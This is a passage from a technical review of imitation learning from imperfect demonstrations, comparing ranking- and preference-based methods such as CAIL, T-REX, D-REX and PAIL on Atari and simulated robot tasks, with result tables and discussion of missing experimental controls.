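| 40 | 780 | −7.1 ± 1.7 | −24.5 ± 3.0 | −91.8 ± 15.4 |
| 100 | 4,950 | −7.5 ± 2.3 | −30.0 ± 2.7 | −38.6 ± 35.8 |
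| 200 | 19,900 | −7.8 ± 3.0 | −25.2 ± 6.9 | −27.2 ± 37.2 |

CAIL's return barely changes as comparisons are added. It is −8.0 with one comparison and −7.8 with 19,900, while AIRL's is about −26. The experiment isn't precise enough to show that the extra rankings don't help, though. Each figure comes from ten training runs, and the 0.2 difference is uncertain by about 2.6 in either direction. CAIL is only about 3.5 points short of the oracle, so extra rankings could close most of that gap without the experiment detecting it.

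T-REX improves only when at least half of the demonstrations are ranked, and even with all 200 ranked it does no better than AIRL. It has to learn its whole reward function from the ranked demonstrations, whereas CAIL's discriminator also learns from the unranked ones.

2IWIL stays near AIRL's level even with a complete ranking, and a likely reason is that its scores are evenly spaced. If all 200 runs have scores from 1 down to 0, the expert's 40 runs average about 0.9 and hold 36% of the total weight, compared with 20% if unweighted. The remaining 64% still goes to runs from the other four policies.

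2IWIL does better when its scores are accurate. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave it scores based on the true return of the policy behind each demonstration. On two of their three simulated tasks, Ant and a walking robot, it performed only slightly worse than their own method. CAIL's lead over 2IWIL is therefore partly due to 2IWIL's inaccurate scores, though the comparison is fair if only a ranking is available.

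### Why the curve might be flat

One explanation is that the good and bad runs are easy to tell apart. On Reacher, the good runs reach the target with little energy, while the bad ones spin around the centre without getting there. The learner would need only one comparison between a run of each kind to identify the better behaviour, and would then raise or lower the weight of each unranked run according to which one it resembled.

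This works only if the difference between the two ranked trajectories reflects the quality of the policies that produced them. Two trajectories drawn at random from the 200 come from different policies 80% of the time. When both come from the same policy, their order may reflect little more than an easier starting position. If Zhang and colleagues had drawn a new pair for each of ten training runs, about two of the pairs should have been uninformative. Yet the standard deviation of 2.4 rules out even one failure at AIRL's level of −26, which would have pushed it above 6. Either every training run used an informative pair, or an uninformative pair does little harm. The paper doesn't explain how the team chose the two trajectories.

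Alternatively, the training procedure may help regardless of what the ranking contains. Five kinds of behaviour in equal amounts give the policy an inconsistent target, and shifting weight towards any one of them would make the target more consistent. CAIL changes its weights whenever the learned reward disagrees with the ranking, even if the ranking is wrong.

Some evidence counts against this. Zhang and colleagues plotted the average learned weight for each of the five policies, and the better policies had higher weights. They also varied α, the learning rate of the weights, on Ant. The results were stable from 0.001 to 100 and got worse outside that range. At α = 0 the weights would never change and CAIL would reduce to AIRL, so the worse results at low values suggest that changing the weights helps, though a wrong ranking would change them too.

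Finally, −8 may be the best score this kind of learner can reach on Reacher with these demonstrations, however they are weighted. If so, any signal good enough to find the useful runs would reach that score, and a signal better than one comparison could not score higher. Varying the size of the ranking on Ant would have been more informative, since CAIL closed less than half of the gap there.

### The control that is missing

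A few more training runs would separate these explanations, but the paper reports none of them. The most useful would be CAIL with the ranking reversed. If the order matters, the learner should favour the bad trajectories and score below AIRL's −26. If the score stays near −8, the improvement comes from the training procedure, not the ranking.

A random ranking would be less informative with two trajectories, since it can only be right or reversed. With ten, it would get about half of the 45 comparisons right, which would show how much ranking error CAIL tolerates. Training without any ranking would show what the rest of the procedure contributes, and the AIRL result is the paper's closest equivalent.

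A different check, for saturation, is to train AIRL on the expert's 40 runs alone. If that also scores about −8, the extra rankings had no room to improve the result. To find out whether the mixture was easy, the team could have ranked two runs of similar quality.

The order probably does matter, because the weights follow the quality of the policies and the gap to AIRL is so large. If so, the flat curve reflects the Reacher task more than the value of rankings in general. One error-free comparison was enough in a mixture where good and bad runs differed clearly, but I see little reason to expect the same where the differences are subtle.

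Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, ran a similar breakdown on a different weighting method. They score each recorded step of a robot's reach by how directly it heads for the object. Discarding the steps that head too far off course raised the success rate by an average of 26.8 percentage points over unweighted imitation. Also weighting the remaining steps by score brought the gain to 30.1 points, so nearly all of that gain came from discarding steps. A third version, which penalized the policy for resembling the bad steps, gained 40.3 points.

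Bu and colleagues cite CAIL but don't run it. They object that many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, so a reward learned from them may score the data wrongly. Their own results suggest that a policy can improve anyway. In the version that discards and weights, the policy improved even though the learned reward tended to give higher totals to longer runs, which are usually worse on this task.

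### A test with a hundred recorded steps

Jung, Lee and Yoon (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about CAIL in *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They were developing a method for imitation from very little data and used CAIL as one of the baselines on five simulated movement tasks. Each task had 100 state-action pairs as demonstrations, except the two simplest, which had 20. An expert supplied 25%, 50% or 75% of the pairs, and four weaker policies supplied the rest.

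Another baseline was RIL-CO, a 2021 method that uses no labels. It trains its discriminator with a symmetric loss, which limits the damage from demonstrations wrongly treated as expert. This works only if most of the data came from the expert, so the mixture with 25% expert data does not meet the condition.

Jung and colleagues report that with few imperfect demonstrations, CAIL did not outperform 2IWIL or RIL-CO on any benchmark. They attribute this to unstable training, because CAIL updates the weights and the policy together, whereas 2IWIL computes its confidence scores before imitation begins. They also suspect that judging whole trajectories is too coarse to set a weight for each state-action pair.

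They plot CAIL's scores instead of listing them, and each score is an average over only three training runs. On Ant, they report that their method beat 2IWIL by an average of 288% and CAIL by 208%. The smaller lead over CAIL means that CAIL must have scored higher than 2IWIL for at least one of the mixtures on Ant. The claim that CAIL was never superior can still hold if RIL-CO beat it there. 2IWIL did poorly on Ant, averaging 478 with 25 expert pairs out of 100, while the expert averaged 4,787.

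This experiment also used far fewer demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues had few rankings but about 200,000 demonstration steps on Ant, 2,000 times the 100 that Jung and colleagues used. A hundred steps is less than one full Ant run, and Jung and colleagues describe the pairs as individual samples. Such data provides very little basis for ranking whole trajectories, and they don't explain how they constructed a ranking.

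The underlying imitation method may matter as much as the weights. In a separate experiment with 100 pairs from the expert alone, AIRL averaged −214 on HalfCheetah, a running task, and 910 on a walking task, while GAIL averaged 2,035 and 3,513. If Jung and colleagues ran CAIL in its published form, which is built on AIRL, it would have performed poorly on those two tasks even with perfect weights. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison by rebuilding 2IWIL on AIRL.

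The two papers' results are compatible. CAIL can do well with very few rankings when it has thousands of recorded steps to apply them to, but there is no good evidence that it works when demonstrations are scarce.

### Later work

Other papers on mixed demonstrations discuss CAIL without testing it. Wang and colleagues describe it but leave it out of their experiments, and *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) mentions it as related work. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method's features with those of eight others, including GAIL and behavioural cloning, but omits CAIL.

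Pan and colleagues' method is relevant to the Reacher result because it also needs very little input from a judge. Their data come from several demonstrators who mix good and bad actions in different proportions. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair, then use the differences between demonstrators to separate the data into two kinds of behaviour. The data don't show which kind is good, so they ask an expert, and they say one query is enough. On simulated control tasks, the resulting policies performed about as well as policies trained only on the good data.

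The method assumes that all the demonstrators share the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour, which is a strong assumption for real people. Where it holds, the learner can separate the two almost entirely from unlabelled data, and the expert supplies a single bit of information. The same may have happened on Reacher, where one comparison was enough for CAIL to identify which end of an already well-separated mixture to imitate.

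## T-REX: learning a reward from twelve ranked demonstrations

CAIL reweights demonstrations, whereas T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) learns a reward from the ranking and trains a new policy to maximize it. T-REX performed much worse than CAIL in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But in Brown and colleagues' tests, given twelve poor recordings of an Atari game, it usually produced a policy that outscored all of them.

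### Training the reward network

A neural network predicts a reward for each state, and a run's score is the sum of those rewards. The loss for each pair of ranked runs is −log P, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability that the better run wins. If the better run scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, it is 1.31. Training minimizes the sum of these losses over all pairs.

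The network takes only the state as input (for Atari, four consecutive screen images), so nobody has to record which buttons the player pressed. Brown and colleagues blacked out the score and the number of lives because the network could otherwise rank the runs by the displayed score.

For each of eight games, the twelve demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent saved at intervals during its training, and the researchers ranked them by true score. Twelve runs give 66 comparisons, very little data for a network that reads images, so they cut short segments of 50 to 100 observations from the runs and paired those instead. This gave them 6,000 pairs, about 91 per original comparison. The segment from the better run is always labeled "better", whatever happens in it.

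Many of these labels are therefore wrong or meaningless. Suppose the better player scores a point in 30% of segments and the worse player in 10%. In 66% of the pairs, both segments contain a point or neither does, so the label is arbitrary. In 27%, only the better player's segment contains a point, and in 7% only the worse player's does. Among the pairs that differ, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by almost four to one, which is enough for the network to learn that scoring is good. The network will also learn to reward anything else that is more common in the better runs.

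Brown and colleagues required the better run's segment to start no earlier than the worse run's. Otherwise, training would often pair the opening of a good game with the end of a bad one, where the worse player may have made more progress. They found that this rule improved performance. It also builds in the assumption that later states are better, which suits most games.

On Enduro, a racing game, using short segments produced a policy that scored no points, so the team used 2,000 pairs of full runs instead, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

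### Eight Atari games

The table compares the best of the twelve demonstrations with the policy that T-REX trained. The last column is a baseline from a later paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, in which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained an agent on a reward of 1 for every step it survived, with no demonstrations or ranking. They didn't run it on Hero.

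| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Survival reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 624 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. Each T-REX figure is the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

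The survival column makes the result less impressive. T-REX uses a function to keep its predicted reward between 0 and 1, so every extra step of play adds reward. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also beat the best demonstration given to T-REX in five of the seven games where the comparison is possible, and it outscored T-REX on Beam Rider. The strongest evidence that the agent learned from the ranking comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can stay alive indefinitely without playing, and from Breakout, where T-REX scored three times as much as the survival agent.

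T-REX also did well against an earlier system that used far more feedback, combining demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons collected during training. That system's demonstrations scored on average 38 times as high as T-REX's. Of the seven games both papers covered, T-REX scored higher on Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, and lower on the other four.

### Hero, Pong and Q*bert

Brown and colleagues checked each learned reward on runs that the network had not seen, including runs much better than any demonstration, by comparing its total for each run with the true score. The two agreed well on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They agreed less well on Hero, Pong and Q*bert, and the policies for these games went wrong in different ways.

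In Hero, where the player has to find a way through a maze, blow up walls and rescue people, the T-REX policy scored zero. The team attributes this to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. When the demonstrations came from novice human players, T-REX also failed on two other maze games, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, but it beat the best novice at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball.

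In Pong, the network learned to reward long games without a clear winner, probably because all the demonstrators lost. The best lost by 6 points and the average one by about 16, and narrow losses usually last longer than heavy ones. Game length therefore predicts the ranking quite well among these twelve runs, but stops being a good guide once a player starts to win. The policy still scored −2, slightly better than the best demonstration.

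The Q*bert score of 32,346 is the highest in the table, even though the learned reward extrapolated poorly. That reward happened to lead the agent to a repeatable way of scoring points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration.

### Rankings with mistakes in them

So far the rankings contained no errors. To test how much error T-REX tolerates, the team took nine poor runs of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and randomly swapped neighbours in the ranking. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs (five or six of 36) were in the wrong order. This is a mild test, because swapping neighbours mostly misorders runs of similar quality. A judge who consistently mistook speed for skill would misorder runs that are much further apart in quality.

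In a harder test, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched pairs of Atari runs side by side and picked the better run or said they weren't sure. The team collected six answers per pair, took the most common one, and dropped pairs with no winner, which left 54 to 59 pairs per game.

| Game | Crowd's pairs in the right order | T-REX, crowd's ranking | T-REX, true ranking |
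|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63% | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 88% | 253 | 221 |
| Enduro | 59% | 0.03 | 587 |
| Hero | 78% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 80% | −13 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 76% | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 655 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 1,005 | 1,033 |

The paper reports accuracy from 63% to 88%, though its table lists 58.6% for Enduro. The policy still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

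This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. On Beam Rider, the crowd misranked more than a third of the pairs and the score didn't fall, but an agent rewarded only for surviving did even better, so the labels may hardly have mattered. On Enduro, where surviving earns no points, the noisy ranking produced a policy that scored almost zero. Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders are better evidence, since T-REX clearly beat the survival agent on all three using the crowd's ranking, which had at least 80% of pairs right in each game.

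The type of mistake matters as well as the number. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated judges whose errors depended on the clips, such as judges who made more mistakes when two clips looked alike. They tested a leading method that detects and filters out bad labels on simulated robots, with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong. Some of these errors were much harder for it to handle than random ones, and methods with no filter did better in most settings. Their experiments used a thousand or more comparisons, and a filter has even less data when there are only 66.

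### Keeping the policy near the data

Pan and colleagues object that T-REX's reward stays fixed while the policy moves into unfamiliar states. One remedy is to keep the policy close to recorded actions. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) uses T-REX to learn a reward from a few ranked runs, labels a large fixed dataset with it, and trains a policy on that dataset without further trial and error. The training objective favors high predicted return and penalizes departures from the recorded actions.

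They tested it on twelve datasets of simulated walking and running robots and one from a 3D video game, with rankings based on true returns. Their main result is a total normalized score of 1,052, compared with 1,026 for the same method trained on the true reward. However, that total uses the share of ranked runs that worked best on each dataset. The totals over the twelve robot datasets, using the same share on every dataset, are as follows.

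| Runs ranked | Total score |
|---|---|
| All | 960 |
| 50% | 987 |
| 10% | 971 |
| 5% | 963 |
| None (true reward) | 992 |

Ranking 5% of the runs worked as well as ranking all of them, and came within 3% of training on the true reward. This resembles CAIL's flat curve on Reacher, but here the team also ran a control with random rewards in place of the learned ones. The total fell to 300, so the learned reward clearly matters. The team doesn't explain why more rankings didn't help.

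### Rankings that need no judge

The easiest way to get a ranking is to record an agent as it learns and order its demonstrations by time. Brown and colleagues did this, assuming that later runs are better. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, this worked about as well as the true ranking. In the group with the best demonstrations, the policy ran a distance of 155 with the time-based ranking and 143 with the true one, while the best demonstration covered 90. On Hopper the results were mixed, but the policies still outperformed the demonstrations. On Ant, T-REX failed with the better group of demonstrations under both rankings, covering 7.3 with the true ranking and 1.3 with the time-based one, while the best demonstration covered 55.

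This only works if someone recorded the learner improving. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), from the same paper as the survival test, instead generates bad runs from ordinary unranked demonstrations.

1. Clone a policy from the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone with noise, so that with probability ε it takes a random action instead of its own choice. Repeat this for several values of ε.
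3. Rank every run by its noise level, with the least noisy runs at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train a policy on it.

For Atari, the team used noise levels of 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 runs at each. This gave 4,000 pairs of runs at different noise levels, from which the team cut 40,000 pairs of segments. Every ranking relies on one assumption, that more noise makes a run worse.

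The argument for this assumption is that noise replaces good actions with random ones. If the clone picks the best action with probability β and there are many actions to choose from, the chance of a suboptimal action is about 1 − β(1 − ε). With β = 0.6, this rises from 40% with no noise to 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. However, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. It scored 95 on Breakout, against 59 for the best demonstration, and 973 against 188 on HalfCheetah. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14 and did worse than both the plain clone (8.6) and the survival agent (−5.3). On Q*bert it exploited a known loophole in the game.

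D-REX also needed some human help. The learned reward sometimes gave the agent a small positive amount just for staying alive, so the agent would stay at the start screen to collect it. The team fixed this by adding four runs in which the player does nothing and ranking them last, which amounts to a human judgement that doing nothing is bad.

### When noise is a poor judge

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) measured how performance falls as noise rises on five Atari games and five simulated robots. The curve was usually S-shaped, and its position and steepness varied from task to task. D-REX doesn't account for this because it uses only the order of the noise levels. Given three runs, its loss places the middle one halfway between the others. It therefore treats runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise the same as runs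 with 0%, 50% and 100%, even though the run with 1% noise is almost as good as the one with none.

Their own method, SSRR, first uses AIRL to get a rough reward and policy. It adds noise to the policy, fits an S-shaped curve to the rough reward as a function of noise level, and trains a new reward to match the curve. They compared both methods by the correlation between the learned and true rewards, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

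| Task | D-REX, noisy clones | D-REX, SSRR's runs | SSRR, same runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

D-REX failed for different reasons on Hopper and Ant. On Hopper, the reward it learned from a clone's runs was useless, but the reward it learned from runs of SSRR's stronger starting policy was good. SSRR also failed with the clone's runs (−0.05), so the problem was the clone. On Ant, D-REX did worse with SSRR's runs, while SSRR did very well with the same ones, so the problem was D-REX's loss, which uses only the order of the runs.

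The final policies differed less than these correlations suggest. On Hopper, D-REX's policy scored 1,574 and SSRR's 3,298, while the best demonstration scored 1,253. But for each method, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which is only possible with access to the true reward.

In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) make two further objections. The damage from a random action depends on whether it comes at a critical moment, and noisy runs show only a narrow range of the ways to do a task badly. For example, random steering rarely produces the mistake of a careful driver who always takes the wrong exit.

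### Preferences from task progress

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) replaces noise with a measure of a run's progress. The method compares the robot's camera images with those of a few successful demonstrations. A run scores high if it has passed through the stages of a demonstration in the right order, and its score never goes down once the robot has completed a stage.

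Each segment's score is then its progress at the end minus its progress at the start. Adding up the progress at every step instead would favour segments that come late in a run. For example, a robot that stands still for ten steps at a progress of 0.8 would total 8, while one that advances steadily from 0.1 to 0.6 would total about 3.5. Taking the difference gives the still robot 0 and the advancing one 0.5. On one task, using the difference instead of the sum raised the success rate from 32% to 97%. T-REX handles the same problem crudely with its rule about starting times, and it gives each segment the rank of the whole run, whereas this method labels each segment separately.

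The method scores each segment against several demonstrations, keeps the highest score, and discards pairs whose scores are too close. It then uses the comparisons to adjust an existing policy directly, without learning a reward, by raising the probability of the actions in the preferred segment and lowering the probability of those in the other segment.

Luu and colleagues started from policies that succeeded about 40% of the time on five simulated robot arm tasks. For each task, they used about 120 demonstrations (80 for Tool Hang) and 500 of the policy's own rollouts. They also tried labels from Robometer, a general reward model for robots.

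| Task | Success with progress labels | Success with Robometer labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 96.7% | 38.7% |
| Move a can to a bin | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 72.0% | 40.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 58.7% | 28.0% |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | 56.0% | 31.3% |

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a much larger set of comparisons, generated from more than a million recordings. They paired successful runs with failed ones, runs of the right task with runs of the wrong one, and videos with partly rewound copies. They also cut every video to eight frames so that the model couldn't use length as a sign of quality, as T-REX appears to have done in Pong. Even so, Robometer's labels helped on only one of Luu and colleagues' tasks.

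A second experiment was closer to the scarce-data case. Luu and colleagues fine-tuned a robot model with 3 billion parameters on ten household tasks, using five demonstrations and 20 rollouts per task. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Cloning the demonstrations and the successful rollouts reached 64.8%, even though that method used the simulator's record of which rollouts succeeded. On one task, putting two pots on a stove, none of the 20 rollouts succeeded and neither method helped.

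A moderate threshold for discarding close pairs worked best. A stricter one made the remaining labels nearly perfect, but left so few that performance dropped sharply.

These comparisons take no human time, but they need good demonstrations to measure progress against. Ten to twenty were enough on the two tasks where the team varied the number. Most of their data came from operators of mixed skill, and they used the shortest demonstrations as references, so the method still involves ranking demonstrations, in this case by speed. It can also mismeasure a run's progress when something blocks the camera, or when the robot must undo some of its progress to finish the task.

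## PAIL: using preferences to weight demonstrations instead of to reward actions

T-REX trains its policy directly on a reward learned from comparisons. *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also learns a reward from comparisons, but uses it to weight the demonstrations. In this method, Preference Aided Imitation Learning (PAIL), the policy learns by imitating the weighted set. PAIL calculates the weights from a formula, whereas CAIL finds them by bilevel optimization.

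1. A judge compares pairs of short segments from the demonstrations. PAIL fits a reward model to the answers with a Bradley–Terry loss, using the average of three networks.
2. PAIL adds up this reward along each demonstration, discounting later steps, and converts the total into a weight.
3. A discriminator learns a second reward, high on the weighted demonstrations and low on the policy's own behaviour. The policy trains by trial and error on this second reward.
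4. Every 100,000 steps, PAIL adds the three recent rollouts that score highest under the first reward to the demonstrations. The judge then compares more segments, and PAIL refits the reward and recalculates the weights.

Over a million steps of training, this adds about 30 runs to the original ten, so the judge has to stay available throughout. To get the most from each new question, PAIL picks pairs on which its three networks disagree.

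### From scores to weights

Let r_i be the total learned reward of demonstration i and ρ_i its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Cao and colleagues choose the weights that maximize

Σ ρ_i r_i − β Σ ρ_i log ρ_i.

The first sum is the weighted average score of the runs. Maximizing it alone would put all the weight on the top-scoring run. The second term is β times the entropy of the weights, which is largest when the weights are all equal. The temperature β sets the balance between the two terms.

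Because the weights must add up to 1, the derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Setting the derivative with respect to ρ_i to zero gives

r_i − β log ρ_i − β − λ = 0,

so ρ_i is exp(r_i/β) times a constant that is the same for every run. Making the weights add up to 1 fixes the constant:

ρ_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

Only the gaps between scores matter. A run that scores β points more than another gets 2.7 times its weight. For three runs, the formula gives these weights:

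| Run | Score | Weight at β = 10 | Weight at β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 72.8% | 45.7% |
| B | 90 | 26.8% | 37.4% |
| C | 50 | 0.5% | 16.8% |

At the lower temperature, the bad run C gets almost no weight, but B also loses most of its weight, even though it was nearly as good as A. At the higher temperature, A and B get about equal weight, but C keeps a sixth of the total.

The right temperature depends on the scale of the learned scores, and a few comparisons don't determine that scale. Cao and colleagues used 50 on twelve of their 18 datasets and as low as 7 on another, and they give no rule for choosing it. In a test on a two-legged walking robot, performance peaked at 7 and 15 and was worse at lower and higher temperatures. They describe PAIL as robust to the temperature, but anyone without access to the true return would have to guess it.

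### Quality error and consistency error

Cao and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy's return can fall below that of the best policy that supplied demonstrations. They assume that each step's true reward is between 0 and 1, so with discount factor γ no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). Divided by that maximum, the shortfall is at most the sum of two errors plus a term for limited data and imperfect imitation.

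- **Quality error:** 4n × exp(−(h − l)/β), where h is the highest score among the best policy's runs, l is the highest score among all other runs, and n is the number of those other runs.
- **Consistency error:** 4 × (exp((h − m)/β) − 1), where m is the lowest score among the best policy's runs.

The quality error comes from weight left on worse runs. Lowering β reduces it, provided that the top-scoring run came from the best policy. The consistency error arises when runs of that policy get different scores, so the learner copies an unrepresentative sample of the policy's behaviour. Raising β reduces this error.

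If A and B in the table came from the best policy and C from a worse one, raising β from 10 to 50 increases the quality error from 0.03 to 1.5 and reduces the consistency error from 6.9 to 0.9. Their sum is lowest, at about 2.3, when β is 37. But a shortfall can't be more than 1 on this scale, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee here at any temperature. It would give one if the best policy's runs had nearly equal scores. For example, with B at 99 instead of 90, the sum at β = 10 would be 0.45.

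The bound explains why an intermediate temperature works best. But it treats the scores as given, so it doesn't show how many comparisons are needed to get good ones. It also covers only the weighting, not the added runs.

### Ten demonstrations and sixty comparisons

The main experiments used 18 datasets of simulated walking and running robots. Fifteen came from five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with low-, medium- and high-quality demonstrations, and three came from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each dataset had ten demonstrations produced by reinforcement learning agents at different stages of training. A program with access to the true reward made 60 comparisons between segments of 50 or 100 steps.

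In the table, 1 is roughly the best achievable return. The columns on the right show a rerun with 1,400 comparisons for the methods that use comparisons.

| Method | Use of comparisons | MuJoCo, 60 | Control Suite, 60 | MuJoCo, 1,400 | Control Suite, 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIL | Weight demonstrations | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| SAIL-SAC | None | 0.49 | 0.38 | – | – |
| MCE-IRL | None | 0.48 | 0.41 | – | – |
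| BC-PEBBLE | Reward a cloned policy | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| AILP | Train the discriminator | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| PEBBLE | Reward the policy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Best demonstration | – | 0.68 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Average demonstration | – | 0.50 | 0.66 | – | – |

MCE-IRL gives all ten demonstrations equal weight, and on MuJoCo it performs at about their average. SAIL-SAC weights them using its discriminator, without any human input, and gains almost nothing. PAIL matched or beat the best demonstration on 16 of the 18 datasets.

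PEBBLE and BC-PEBBLE train the policy directly on a reward learned from comparisons. With 1,400 comparisons, they nearly caught up with PAIL on the Control Suite, which supports Cao and colleagues' explanation that direct optimization needs far more feedback. That explanation doesn't fit MuJoCo, where the extra comparisons didn't help and PEBBLE's score on Hopper fell from 0.78 to 0.29. Both methods probably had some other problem on the MuJoCo tasks, so the gap there overstates PAIL's advantage.

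Cao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons on the medium-quality dataset for Walker2d, the two-legged walker. Two comparisons raised the score by almost 0.4 over using none, and the gains levelled off at 20. The comparisons affect both the weights and which runs are added, so the 0.4 gain isn't due to weighting alone.

They also had the program give wrong answers at random on two datasets. Performance held up until about 10% of the answers (six of 60) were wrong, then gradually declined.

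Cao and colleagues did not include CAIL in their experiments. They argue that it can't handle data without optimal demonstrations, but the Ant test without the expert's runs is evidence against that. The better-supported difference between PAIL and CAIL is that CAIL adds no new runs.

### Why a reward can be good enough to weight but not to optimize

To see why PAIL needed so few comparisons, Cao and colleagues gave each method 60 comparisons and measured the correlation between its learned rewards and the true rewards.

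| Learned reward | Data on which they tested it | Walker2d | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIL's | Demonstrations, including added runs | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| PAIL's | PEBBLE's training data | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| PAIL's | BC-PEBBLE's training data | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| PEBBLE's | PEBBLE's training data | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| BC-PEBBLE's | BC-PEBBLE's training data | 0.33 | 0.65 |

PAIL's reward was accurate on the demonstrations it had to weight but much less accurate on other data. On the Cheetah running task, its correlation with the true reward fell from 0.86 on the demonstrations to 0.12 on the data that PEBBLE collected. A policy optimizing that reward would have encountered unfamiliar states like these from the start. PEBBLE's own reward was no more accurate on the data PEBBLE collected, although it was fitted to comparisons of that data.

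Part of the fall may be an artefact, because correlation tends to be lower when the data vary little in quality, and a failing agent may produce mostly similar bad behaviour. But a narrow range can't easily explain the Walker2d result, where PAIL's reward scored 0.65 and PEBBLE's scored 0.10 on the same data.

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small example of how a single reward error can mislead an optimizer. The recorded runs from state 1 go through state 3 to state 5, or through state 4 to state 6. The first is the best route. Another recorded step goes from state 4 to state 5, and its learned reward is 3 when the true value is 2. An optimizer can combine recorded steps into a new route from 1 to 4 to 5, which the error makes look better than the best one. A learner that chooses only among the complete recorded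 runs from state 1 cannot choose that route, so the error does no harm.

PAIL has the same protection when it uses preferences to weight demonstrations. The policy trains on the discriminator's reward, so if that reward is too high in some state, the policy visits the state more often and the discriminator learns to lower its reward. Between refits, nothing similar corrects the reward learned from comparisons, but the policy can't optimize that reward directly.

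The difference shows in an artificial navigation task where an agent had to reach a target without leaving a circle. Cao and colleagues supplied 600 demonstrations and 500 comparisons. PAIL reached the target 87% of the time and left the circle 1.7% of the time. PEBBLE learned a reward that was high over a broad area, and it reached the target in 0.4% of trials and left the circle in 75%. Unweighted imitation stayed inside the circle but reached the target only 46% of the time, partly because it also learned to reward the spots where some cautious demonstrators had stopped short.

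### What the added runs contribute

On the medium-quality Walker2d data, unweighted imitation scored 0.48 and the best demonstration 0.65. Cao and colleagues report that weighting alone brought the policy up towards the best demonstration, and that adding runs took it well past, to 0.88. Weighting therefore raised the score by at most about 0.17, and the added runs raised it by at least 0.23.

Adding new runs is of little use if the learner keeps imitating the bad old ones just as much. When Cao and colleagues set the temperature to infinity, which gives every demonstration the same weight, the policy did significantly worse, apparently even when new runs were still being added.

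On other datasets the split is less clear. With low-quality Hopper demonstrations, PAIL scored 0.93, while the best demonstration scored 0.35 and unweighted imitation only 0.17, so new runs probably account for most of the gain. On the low-quality data for Humanoid, a simulated human body, unweighted imitation already scored 0.74 against 0.53 for the best demonstration, so it beat the demonstrators without any comparisons.

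Choosing runs to add brings back some of the risk of direct optimization, because the reward has to score behaviour that no original demonstration contains. This risk is limited because the candidates come from a policy that imitates the demonstrations, so they are less unfamiliar than PEBBLE's data, and because the new comparisons cover the added runs. In 17 of the 18 datasets, the added runs were better than the originals.

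### One weight for a whole run

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that PAIL can't separate the good parts of a run from the bad ones, because it gives each run a single weight. The policy might combine good parts of different runs by chance during training, and PAIL could then add the result to its demonstrations, but nothing steers the policy towards such combinations.

The reward model scores every step, but those scores may be unreliable as finer weights because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on each segment's total reward. A five-step segment with a total of 5 could have a reward of 1 at every step, or 5 at one step and 0 at the rest, and the loss would be the same.

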